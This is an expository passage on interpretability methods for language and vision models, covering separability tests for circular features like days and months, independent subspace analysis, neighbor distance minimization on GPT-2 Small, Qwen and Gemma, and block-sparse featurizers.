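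The mixture index uses an ε of 0.1 and a gradient descent search for the best band. Because a point is either inside the band or outside it, a sharp-edged band provides no useful gradient. The search therefore starts with blurred edges and sharpens them over 10,000 steps.

### A square, a circle and a bell curve

Suppose the points fill a square of side 1 evenly. Along the sides, the coordinates are independent. At 45 degrees they are not, because a point at the extreme of one coordinate is at a corner, where the other coordinate must be zero. To calculate the mutual information, we can use

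I(a; b) = h(a) + h(b) − h(a, b),

where h is entropy, a measure of spread that equals the logarithm of the area (or length) for an even distribution. The joint entropy is ln 1 = 0 at every angle. At 45 degrees each coordinate has a triangular distribution with entropy ½ − ½ ln 2, so the mutual information is 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The correlation is zero at both angles, since the square has the same variance in every direction. Correlation therefore can't find the right rotation, but mutual information can.

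On a circle, knowing a leaves at most two possible values for b, so no rotation makes a and b independent. The exact mutual information is infinite at every angle. Estimating it on a grid gives a finite value, but halving the cell width adds about one bit, so a circle's score is hard to interpret without the grid size.

The earlier case of two independent bell curves of the same width is a round Gaussian. Its density is proportional to exp(−(a² + b²)/2), which is a product of a function of a and a function of b, and it keeps that form after any rotation. The two coordinates are therefore independent at every angle, so the test can show that the feature is reducible but can't identify a unique split.

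A fourth shape shows why the definition needs the mixture condition. If half the points lie on one line and half on a perpendicular line, the coordinates are far from independent, because a nonzero value of one means that the other is zero. With unlimited data, the two indices have these values:

| Shape | Least mutual information | Largest share in a band (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| even square | 0 | 11% |
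| circle | infinite | 22% |
| round Gaussian | 0 | 8% |
| two crossed lines | 0.69 nats | just over 50% |

Neither index has a natural cut-off. For some synthetic shapes, Engels and colleagues take a minimum below 0.5 bits to suggest separability, but a square has only 0.44 bits even at the angle that gives the highest value.

### Independent subspace analysis

Signal processing had already studied the separability question in any number of dimensions. Suppose several microphones record two conversations in one room. The speakers within a conversation respond to each other, but the conversations are independent. *Independent subspace analysis* models the recordings as

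x = As, with s = (s₁, …, s_k),

where the groups s₁, …, s_k are independent of each other, the variables within a group may depend on each other, and the invertible matrix A mixes them all. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the special case in which every group has one variable. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, extended ICA to larger groups and illustrated the idea with electrical recordings of the heart. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) worked with groups of equal size and modelled the dependence within each group explicitly, which made the search more efficient.

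No method can recover the original variables exactly, because any invertible change within a group of variables leaves the groups independent. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis calls a group irreducible if it contains no smaller part that is independent of the rest. Theis proves, however, that if the data have a finite covariance and no Gaussian part, there is only one way to split them into irreducible independent groups, apart from the order of the groups and changes within them. The data therefore determine the number and size of the parts, so nobody has to choose them in advance. In *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, Gutch and Theis (2012) later gave an algorithm based on a proof of uniqueness.

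Gaussian parts are the exception. Algorithms usually begin by *whitening* the data, applying a linear map that removes correlations and gives every direction a variance of one. Any Gaussian parts then form a single round Gaussian, and its coordinates are independent however the axes are rotated. Theis therefore treats them as one block. The data determine which subspace the block occupies but not how to divide it.

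Whitening can also reveal independent parts that the definition of a reducible feature misses, because the definition allows rotations but no stretching or shearing. If a and b are independent and evenly distributed in the earlier oblique example, h = a(1, 0) + b(1, 1), the points fill a parallelogram, and no rotation makes their coordinates independent. The separability index would therefore be above zero, even though the feature is a sum of two independent parts. Whitening turns the parallelogram into a square, and a rotation then separates the two parts. This works in general because independent parts are uncorrelated and so end up at right angles after whitening. Without whitening, a high separability index is therefore evidence only against an orthogonal split.

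It also matters whether the method allows for parts of different sizes. Theis mixed a two-dimensional irreducible part with a one-dimensional one and ran three standard ICA algorithms, which look for single independent variables. None recovered the original mixing matrix in any of 100 runs, although two of the three found the two subspaces. This suggests the shortcut of running ICA first and then grouping the coordinates that remain dependent. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* gives a condition on the entropies of the parts under which this works.

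### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidate subspaces in language models. They expected an autoencoder to represent a circle with many directions spread around it. With only two directions spanning the plane, both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Neighbouring directions on the circle have a high cosine similarity, so grouping directions by this similarity should reveal the plane.

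In GPT-2 Small, they sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's directions alone and looked at the principal components. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, with the items in the right order around each circle. The circles were clearest in the second and third components, because the first mostly measured how strongly the feature was active.

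They then scored all 1,000 clusters with the two indices and ranked them by the product of S and 1 − M. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The indices therefore pick out circles far more often than chance would, but several clusters with no known interpretation scored higher than days.

Mistral 7B had 65,536 directions at layer 8, too many for the same clustering algorithm. Engels and colleagues instead linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, cut links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected roughly 2,000 clusters, and only those for days and months were clearly irreducible and interpretable. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

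Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that clustering directions by cosine similarity may miss multi-dimensional features. A few directions that jointly span a subspace may be almost perpendicular to each other, and directions that each cover a different stretch of a curve need not be similar either. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the three directions that best represented each of three known concepts (colours, days and temperature) and checked which similarity measures would group them correctly. Cosine similarity failed, but two measures based on which directions are active together succeeded: the probability that one is active given that another is, and a statistical model of pairwise influence that discounts indirect links. The test used only nine directions, but it suggests that cosine clustering does overlook some multi-dimensional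 features.

### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues asked models with these circles questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got 8 and 10 right, so a circle in the representation doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

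To intervene, they took the model's hidden representation at the token for the starting day or month and fitted a linear map from its top five principal components to a circle. They then moved the representation to the point for a different day or month and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. The circle intervention usually worked better than swapping all five components, but the comparison is uneven because that swap left the rest of the vector in place, where traces of the original day or month could interfere.

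The plane from the autoencoder also worked, although nobody had fitted it to these questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day within that plane made the new answer score 2.01 higher than the original on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane from the principal components. When the researchers applied both planes at layer 6 without refitting the circle, the gap was 2.32 for the autoencoder's plane and almost zero for the principal-component plane.

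These experiments show that the plane can supply the day the question starts from. They do not show whether the model adds by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, find that Llama 3.1 8B does not. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Using DAS, they located the addition at layer 18 on the last token of the prompt, where no circle of months is detectable until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the result from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases (counting answers too large by exactly 100 as correct) and never named a month. They did not test Mistral, which might work differently.

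### A ring or seven points

The days of the week in GPT-2 and Mistral mostly form separate clusters around the circle. Engels and colleagues looked for values between the clusters using phrases such as "very early on Monday". They found that early times shift the representation towards the previous day and late times shift it towards the next. This would be consistent with a plane that represents time continuously.

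Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this interpretation. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. To test whether position on the circle affects the model's output, they steered the representation on prompts whose answer is an hour. Steering halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same distance along the difference between late and early times, a direction outside the circle's plane, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the days.

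They also looked for intermediate states in web excerpts that ended with the name of a day. The points for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifts all seven days together. After they subtracted this shared shift, seven distinct clusters remained. The test could not have found the "weekend" representation that Engels and colleagues saw between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral, because every excerpt ended with one of the seven names.

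If the days are seven separate states, it is less certain that the plane is a single part. Seven equally likely points, evenly spaced on a circle, have a minimum mutual information of about 1.35 nats, so they are not separable. But a line can pass through two of the points and miss the other five, which literally satisfies the mixture condition with a share of 2/7. Four equally likely, evenly spaced points are separable, because they are the corners of a square, which two independent coin flips would also produce. A circle of four seasons would therefore count as two separate yes-or-no variables, one for "spring or summer" and one for "summer or autumn".

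### What the test depends on

Whether two features are independent depends on the inputs as well as the network. Italian towns that are further north tend to be further west, so latitude and longitude are dependent across those towns, even if they are independent in some other set of places. The same plane in the same network could therefore be separable on one dataset and irreducible on another.

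The estimate also depends on the number of points. With the grid above, 1,000 points from a square with independent coordinates would give an estimate of more than a quarter of a nat, only because chance makes the cell counts uneven. That is almost as large as the true value at 45 degrees. The error shrinks as points are added, so features that are rarely active can look less separable than common ones.

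In higher dimensions, both the search and the estimate become much harder. A five-dimensional subspace has ten rotation angles, and a grid with 40 cells per side would have about 100 million cells. Engels and colleagues instead averaged the two-dimensional scores for neighbouring pairs of principal components, which can miss a split that runs across several pairs. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared estimators that avoid grids in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* and found that none was best in every setting. On a high-dimensional benchmark with a true value of 4 bits, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that the best version of one neural estimator gave 3.51 bits with 16,384 samples and 1.14 with 256. Two versions of another gave 131 and 412 bits with the larger sample. An index that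 takes the minimum over rotations is especially vulnerable to such errors, because the search tends to select rotations where the estimate is too low. This problem also affects methods that divide the whole hidden space by minimising dependence.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show how the network uses the subspace. When Llama adds numbers, for example, it represents the sum by its position on several circles, including ones that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Feucht and colleagues found separate groups of neurons computing different circles. But the position on the circle of 10 determines the positions on the other two, so a test of independence would not separate it from them. A test could also separate two variables that are independent in the data, even though a later layer may always combine them.

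Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, and they describe a causal alternative in an appendix. It applies to a subspace where swapping the contents between prompts always swaps the model's answers too. The test is whether this subspace splits into perpendicular parts that each have the same property and whose effects combine without interacting. They did not adopt this as their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, so it can't be used to search for features whose purpose isn't already known.

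## Dividing the whole space without labels

*Neighbor distance minimization* (NDM), which Huang and Hahn presented at ICLR 2026, divides a model's whole representation space into perpendicular subspaces. It determines their number, sizes and orientation from a large sample of hidden representations. It needs neither a candidate subspace, as the separability test does, nor a hypothesis about a variable, as an interchange intervention does.

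### Features that exclude one another

The method is based on an explanation of why a network would have separate subspaces. Huang and Hahn argue that *mutual exclusiveness* may matter more for superposition than the usual explanation, sparsity, which means that each feature is absent from most inputs. If the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. Overlapping directions cause errors mainly when several features are present at once, so features that never occur together can share a few dimensions, while training should push features that often occur together towards right angles.

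Suppose features come in groups, and are mutually exclusive within each group and independent across groups. Each group should then get its own subspace, with superposition inside it. A group resembles a variable, with its features as the possible values. Shai and colleagues also predict perpendicular subspaces, but derive them from conditional independence.

The toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions illustrates the idea. It computes

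h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

and training makes x′ match x. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In each group of 20, no feature is present a quarter of the time, and otherwise exactly one is, with a strength between 0 and 1. The entries of WᵀW are the inner products between feature directions. After training, the two perpendicular subspaces appeared in this matrix as two square blocks of nonzero entries along the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. Each group took up five dimensions.

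Small overlaps appeared between the two groups when they occurred together less often. Huang and Hahn left each group empty 75 percent of the time instead of 25, so both were present on only 6 percent of inputs instead of 56. With four groups in ten dimensions, too few for all of them, the two groups with the rarer features shared directions.

Perpendicular subspaces can also lower the loss without exclusive groups. Jermyn (2022), in *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, considers n equally important features and a loss that depends only on the overlap between each pair of directions. Dividing the features among k perpendicular subspaces reduces the number of overlapping pairs from about n²/2 to n²/(2k), but the remaining pairs overlap more because each subspace has fewer dimensions. Many small subspaces are best if small overlaps add almost as much loss as large ones. If the loss grows faster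 than roughly the square of the overlap, a single undivided space is best. Finding perpendicular subspaces in a network therefore wouldn't confirm that exclusion caused them. In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda adds that overlap is most harmful between features that occur together, which fits Huang and Hahn's account.

### Features that occur together but lie close

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also gives evidence against the premise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained a network of the same form on Wikipedia passages, using 10,000 features that each recorded whether a particular word occurred in the passage. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, matching the tendency of neighbouring months to occur in the same passages. No two months were perpendicular, yet a linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.98. "Christmas"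 lay near "December", so a passage containing "December" gave the network some evidence for "Christmas". Overlap between features that occur together can thus help a network instead of adding noise.

Such arrangements appeared mainly when the network had few hidden dimensions or when training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay matters because keeping d features distinct requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting the data onto its m most important directions requires only m. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. The network reproduced the circle when it had fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, placed features in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10, and made them all perpendicular when it had 12. So co-occurrence leads to right angles only if the network has enough hidden dimensions. Language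 models have far fewer dimensions than words to represent, so the premise may fail for their most strongly correlated features.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes features that overlap because they rarely occur together from features that share a subspace because the relationships between them matter. In its example, the features of a hand game occupy one subspace and the features of a coin occupy a perpendicular one.

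### From nearest neighbours to subspaces

Suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in a horizontal plane and two others point straight up and straight down. Every data point is the sum of one horizontal feature and one vertical feature, each with its own strength. The points fall on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, but they fill an area when projected onto a vertical plane, because the horizontal and vertical strengths vary independently.

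Points on a few lines have much closer neighbours than points spread over an area. With 10,000 points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.00015 on three lines of length 1, compared with 0.005 in a square of side 1. Dividing the space into the horizontal plane and the vertical axis therefore gives smaller distances than dividing it into a vertical plane and the remaining horizontal axis.

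NDM searches for the division with the smallest distances. These are the steps with the best settings for GPT-2 Small:

1. Collect hidden representations from ordinary text. Start with an unrotated space, cut into 24 blocks of 32 coordinates.
2. Apply the current rotation R to a batch of 128 representations and cut each one into its blocks.
3. Within each block, find every point's nearest neighbour among about 410,000 other points. A point can have a different neighbour in each block.
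4. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the average of these distances.
5. After 20,000 steps, begin estimating the mutual information between every pair of blocks, and repeat this every 8,000 steps. Divide each estimate by the two blocks' total number of dimensions.
6. Merge the pairs that score above 0.04, starting with the highest, but merge no block twice in one round. Continue training with the larger blocks, and stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

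The rotation sets the orientation of the subspaces, and merging sets their number and sizes.

In the toy network, NDM started with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with one six-dimensional block for each group. In another toy network, with four groups in 12 dimensions, the normalised mutual information was about 0.5 between blocks in the same group and below 0.03 between all others, so it was clear which blocks to merge. With 160 or 400 features, a few blocks still mixed groups because the optimisation got stuck. Huang and Hahn ran these tests only on toy networks with a clear perpendicular structure, so the tests show that NDM can find such a structure but don't show what it does when there is none.

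### Do shorter distances mean less dependence?

Huang and Hahn also offer a justification that doesn't require exclusive groups. The *total correlation* of blocks X₁, …, X_S is

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S),

where H is entropy. It extends mutual information to more than two variables and is zero exactly when the blocks are all independent. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, which is the last term, so any rotation that lowers the sum of the blocks' entropies lowers C by the same amount. Since a standard estimate of entropy uses the distances between nearest neighbours, reducing those distances should reduce the dependence between blocks.

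The claim about the whole space is exact. It explains why NDM needs a rotation, since a general invertible matrix could shorten every distance by shrinking the space. The link between distance and entropy is heuristic, because the entropy estimate multiplies the average *logarithm* of the distance by the block's dimension, whereas NDM minimises the distance itself. Huang and Hahn report that including the logarithm did not help in preliminary experiments.

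NDM's loss depends on how the variance is distributed among the subspaces, as well as on how independent they are. Suppose four independent coordinates are uniformly distributed, two over a width of 1 and two over a width of 4. The total correlation is zero however we pair them. But the typical distance to a neighbour in a rectangle is proportional to the square root of its area. Pairing equal widths gives distances in proportion to 1 and 4, which add up to 5, while pairing unequal widths gives 2 and 2, which add up to 4. The second grouping would therefore have a lower loss, although it is no more independent than the first.

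Measuring the dependence between blocks after training gives more direct evidence. In four layers of GPT-2 Small, the estimated mutual information between NDM's blocks was clearly lower than between blocks of the same sizes taken from the original neurons. But some of these blocks have 128 dimensions, too many for such estimates to be reliable.

### Five tests on GPT-2 Small

If a subspace holds a variable that the model uses, swapping its contents should change the output, while swapping other subspaces should have little effect. Huang and Hahn tested this on two *circuits*, sets of model components that earlier researchers had traced for particular tasks. In four of the five tests, the model must choose which of two people receives an object. The fifth uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favour endings above 32. Each test swaps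 one subspace at a time, at a point in the residual stream after earlier components have written the information and before later ones read it.

To measure how far the effect is concentrated in a few subspaces, Huang and Hahn use the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If swapping subspace i has the effect Δᵢ, the coefficient for S subspaces is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

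The coefficient is 0 if all the effects are equal and (S − 1)/S if one of the S subspaces has the whole effect. For the starting year, swapping one of 13 subspaces lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and no other lowered it by more than 5.4. The coefficient was therefore 0.72, out of a maximum of 0.92. Huang and Hahn looked at several such distributions and chose to count concentration as satisfactory above 0.6.

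One large subspace could score well by containing almost everything, so they also divide each effect by the subspace's dimension. A subspace could still score well by containing the directions of greatest variance, so a third version divides by variance. The table compares NDM with the strongest alternative, which builds subspaces from clusters of SAE directions using an adaptation of Engels and colleagues' method.

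| Information changed | NDM: effect | NDM: per dimension | NDM: per variance | SAE clusters: effect | SAE clusters: per dimension | SAE clusters: per variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
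| the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The average is 0.71 for NDM and 0.56 for the SAE clusters. Principal components score 0.38 when the smallest subspaces get the directions of greatest variance and 0.32 when the largest get them. The neurons' own axes score 0.21, the same as a random rotation. This doesn't rule out concatenated structure, because the neurons were grouped by their arbitrary order in the model, and another grouping might score higher.

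The SAE clusters score higher than NDM in three of the 15 comparisons, all in layer 8. Their effects are more concentrated for both the name and its position, but NDM scores higher on both when the effects are divided by dimension, so the clusters' advantage may come partly from large subspaces. The clusters also score higher for position when the effects are divided by variance. For the name, the effect under NDM is spread over several subspaces.

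Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings for NDM on these same five tests and reported the best. The averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, so the reported figure is probably somewhat optimistic. But selection doesn't explain NDM's lead over the SAE clusters, because they also chose the best of the settings they tried for the clusters, and 22 of the 24 NDM combinations beat the best SAE result.

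A high Gini coefficient doesn't show that the subspace holds only the variable under test. The tests change one piece of information and locate the effect, but unlike the isolation score in RAVEL, they don't check what else the subspace holds. Whether a name came first or second could fit in one dimension, but NDM's smallest subspaces in GPT-2 have 32, so there is room for other information. In ordinary text, for example, the subspace for the starting year holds whatever token the model is about to copy from earlier in the passage.

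### Reading the subspaces

Huang and Hahn found that broader role in a separate analysis, which looks for inputs that produce similar contents in a subspace. They stored about 1.2 million representations from ordinary text and from prompts for the two tasks. For a given token, they projected its representation onto one subspace and retrieved all the stored tokens whose projections had a cosine similarity to it above 0.85. The features that the retrieved passages share indicate what the subspace holds.

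For the word "a" in a passage about software licences, one subspace retrieved other occurrences of "a", and another retrieved words that also followed "under". A third retrieved tokens at about the same position in their texts, around the 118th, and a fourth retrieved passages about licences and permission. The same four descriptions also fitted these subspaces for other tokens.

Layer 4 had 11 subspaces. Huang and Hahn interpreted five as holding the most recent words in slightly different ways, and one each as holding the previous token, position, topic and repetition. They found no clear interpretation for the other two. The evidence for the previous-token subspace is especially good because the swap test supports the interpretation. Swapping that subspace reduced the logit difference by 3.60, while swapping any other reduced it by at most 0.03.

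Other subspaces have less clear interpretations. The repetition subspace groups different words together if they have already appeared in their passages, but groups other tokens by the current word. Huang and Hahn suggest that the current word may be the subspace's default content, or that NDM failed to separate two subspaces. In one of the uninterpreted subspaces, almost all representations point the same way and differ only in length, which cosine similarity ignores. For several examples in other subspaces, the researchers had to lower the cutoff to 0.7 or 0.75 to retrieve enough passages, which makes those interpretations less precise.

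### Context and stored knowledge

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. No detailed circuits were available for these models, so they used prompts in which two sources of information conflict. For example, a prompt includes the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model later has to complete the same statement. It can copy "Literature" from the context or answer "Physics" from what it learned in training. Without an intervention, Qwen gave the context answer about 60 percent of the time.

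They made two kinds of source input. In one, an invented name replaces Planck's in both places, so the model can still copy the answer but has no stored knowledge of the person. In the other, the invented name replaces only the first mention, so the context no longer contains any information about Planck.

In the middle of Qwen, swapping in one 256-dimensional subspace (out of 1,536 dimensions) from the first kind of source made the model give the context answer every time, as swapping the whole representation did. Swapping in the same subspace from the second kind barely changed the answers. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, mattered for copying from the context but not for stored knowledge. Gemma also had subspaces that affected one mechanism but hardly the other. Subspaces from random rotations, principal components and the original neuron axes tended to affect both together. In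 Qwen, blocks cut from the neuron axes were already nearly independent according to the mutual information estimates, so low dependence alone doesn't produce this separation.

The result is close to a double dissociation, except that the experiment swaps subspaces instead of deleting them. But it doesn't show that either subspace contains the knowledge. A subspace could instead hold the name that the model uses to look up a fact, or a signal that the name has appeared before, so Huang and Hahn say that the subspaces "mediate" the two mechanisms. They also swapped each subspace at every token at once, so the experiment doesn't show where in the sentence each subspace matters. They tried several settings for each model and reported the best.

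### An answer to the patching illusion

Since these tests rely on swaps, they might be vulnerable to the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, in which a direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one. Huang and Hahn give three reasons to trust their results. NDM looks for independent subspaces, not for large effects. They made the swaps in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the risk lower. They also checked what the subspaces encode by reading retrieved passages.

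The first reason is the most convincing. Suppose one axis of a plane is disconnected, the other is dormant, and the misleading directions lie at 45 degrees to both. If we divide the plane along two such directions, the two coordinates have the same magnitude on every natural input, so each determines the other and their mutual information is as high as it can be. NDM's loss is also lower for the original axes. If two points differ by 1 along the disconnected axis, their distances in the two blocks add up to 1 with the original axes and about 1.41 with the rotated ones.

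This protection depends on how well NDM divides the space. Blocks whose score is below the merging threshold can remain partly dependent, and a swap can then create combinations that no input produces. Swap effects also had some influence on the final division of GPT-2, because Huang and Hahn used the Gini scores to choose among settings. This selects for large effects much less strongly than training a direction to maximize its effect.

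### Right angles, block sizes and thresholds

NDM can find only orthogonal splits. Unlike independent subspace analysis, it doesn't whiten the data first, so it may merge two independent variables that lie along oblique directions.

The method can also merge variables that the network represents separately, because it relies on how they vary in the data. Huang and Hahn avoided using RAVEL's attributes in their tests for this reason. A city's country determines its continent, so the mutual information between them is high, and NDM might merge their subspaces even if the model had one for each. The results also depend on the text used to collect representations. With otherwise identical settings, the average Gini coefficient was 0.71 with MiniPile and 0.61 with OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile works better because it is more diverse.

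The division is coarse because NDM can merge blocks but not split them. In GPT-2, every subspace has a multiple of 32 dimensions, so a variable with few values, such as whether a review is positive or negative, can't have its own small subspace. NDM also divides the whole space without leaving a residual for whatever doesn't fit, so some subspaces may have no single meaning.

The number of subspaces depends heavily on the merging threshold. In one set of runs on GPT-2, raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number per layer from 5–8 to 14–19. In the toy network with four groups, any threshold between about 0.03 and 0.49 would have given the same answer, but GPT-2 has no such obvious gap. Huang and Hahn suggest that a hierarchy might describe the space better than a single list. For example, the top level could separate position from the current token, and the token's subspace could divide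 further into the word itself and facts about it. They tried a version of NDM that produces such a hierarchy by repeatedly splitting the whole space, but it took longer to train and its results were no better.

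## When there are more subspaces than dimensions

The parts of a direct sum can't have more dimensions between them than the space has. Suppose three parts of a representation lie in a plane, along the lines through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The point (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with nothing from the third line. It also lies on the third line, with nothing from the other two. Blends of these work as well, since

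(1, 1) = (1 − t)(1, 0) + (1 − t)(0, 1) + t(1, 1)

for every t. Knowing the vector and the lines is no longer enough to know the parts.

A network that uses superposition may have more parts than a direct sum can hold, so researchers need an extra rule for dividing a vector among them. The usual rule is sparsity, which means choosing the division with the fewest active parts. Given the lines through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sparsest division of the vector (1, 1) uses the third line alone. But (2, 1) has no unique sparsest division, because it needs two lines and any two will do: 2(1, 0) + (0, 1), (1, 0) + (1, 1), or 2(1, 1) − (0, 1).

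### When the sparsest division is unique

Signal processing has an exact condition for when a vector can be divided among subspaces in only one way. Call each subspace a block, with a fixed set of directions that span it. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei, 2009) states that divisions into at most k active blocks are unique if and only if the only combination of directions from 2k or fewer blocks that adds up to zero is the one where every coefficient is zero. If a vector had two different divisions, subtracting one from the other would give another combination that adds up to zero. Conversely, if some other combination of 2k blocks adds up to zero, moving half of the blocks to the other side of the equation gives one vector with two divisions.

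So every 2k of the subspaces must form a direct sum, even though the whole collection does not. The three lines meet this condition for k = 1, because any two of them are independent, but not for k = 2. If each subspace has b dimensions and the full space has D, then 2kb can't exceed D.

Nobody can check every set of 2k subspaces when there are thousands. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary:

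k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

where μ is the largest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in another. For the three lines μ is 0.71, so k must be below 1.2, which again allows one active line. When the condition holds and there is no noise, a greedy algorithm that knows the subspaces will find the active ones.

The dictionaries that researchers train can't meet the condition. Dalili and Mahdavi's main model for GPT-2 Small has 4,096 groups of six directions in a space of 768 dimensions, with 20 groups active at a time. If every group uses all six directions, some direction in one group must have a cosine of at least 0.087 with a direction in another, however the groups are arranged, so the condition can cover at most 6 active groups. The divisions might still be unique, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

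### Block-sparse featurizers

An ordinary sparse autoencoder applies the sparsity rule to single directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, apply it to small subspaces instead. Their *block-sparse featurizers* model a representation as

x = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + noise,

where D_g lists the b directions of block g and z_g holds the b coordinates of x's part in that block. Only a few of the z_g are nonzero for any one input, but all the coordinates of an active block can vary freely.

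The featurizer selects active blocks by the length of z_g. Rotating the axes inside a block changes its coordinates but not this length, so the selection depends on the subspace and not on the basis found in training. The featurizer also keeps the coordinates' signs, because applying a ReLU would confine each block to one orthant of its subspace.

Finding the best sparse division exactly is intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations:

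- The *vanilla* version learns a linear encoder and a separate decoder, and keeps the k blocks with the longest z_g.
- The *Grassmannian* version also keeps the k longest, but the directions within each block are perpendicular, and it reads a block by projecting x onto it at right angles. One learned scale factor applies to all blocks.
- The *group lasso* version shortens every z_g by a learned threshold and drops those that reach zero. A penalty on the total length encourages sparsity, so the number of active blocks varies.

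All three compute the code in one pass, without adjusting for overlap between the chosen blocks. In the plane, the projections of (1, 1) onto the three lines have lengths 1, 1 and 1.41, so the Grassmannian rule with k = 1 correctly picks the third. For (2, 1) with k = 2, it picks the first and third lines, and the two projections add up to (3.5, 1.5), which is not a multiple of (2, 1). The sum counts the overlap twice, as it did for orthogonal projections in the earlier oblique example, so there is pressure during training to keep blocks nearly perpendicular if they are often active together.

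To test recovery, Fel and colleagues built artificial data from 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, each in its own randomly oriented subspace of one to three dimensions. The dimensions of these subspaces added up to about 240. Every data point was the sum of four features. For each feature, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how well that block alone rebuilt the feature's contribution. The average R² was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three featurizers and 0.53 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, even though the autoencoder could use as many of its best-fitting directions as the feature had dimensions. A method given the true active subspaces scored 0.99.

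These results show that the featurizers can find such a structure when it exists. The data had no noise and followed the featurizers' assumptions, and the reported results are from each method's best settings.

### How many dimensions a block uses

Fel and colleagues also trained the featurizers on DINOv3, a recent version of the DINO image model, using its 768-dimensional vectors for patches of photographs. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so they couldn't use it to tell which block size was right. They instead compared *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit a representation to a set accuracy.

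Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Specifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has four directions, an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of active directions needs about 330 bits to specify 32 out of 16,384. However, larger blocks need more bits for their coordinates. For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. For the vanilla version, the best size was between one and three, so the advantage over single directions was less consistent. These minima are shallow, so the general tendency is more reliable than any exact size.

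In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun then gave each block 16 dimensions and measured how many it used. The average *stable rank*, which counts each direction according to its strength relative to the strongest one, was between two and four, and blocks rarely exceeded four. They suggest that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, but don't present this as a final answer.

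The figure of about four depends heavily on how rank is measured. Stable rank gives weak directions little weight, so a block can use many of them and still have a low stable rank. The paper's appendix reports effective rank, an entropy-based measure that gives weak directions more weight. For 16-dimensional blocks, it was around 10 in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions and below 3 in the group lasso version. The figure of about four therefore describes the number of strong directions in a block, not the dimension of the subspace it occupies.

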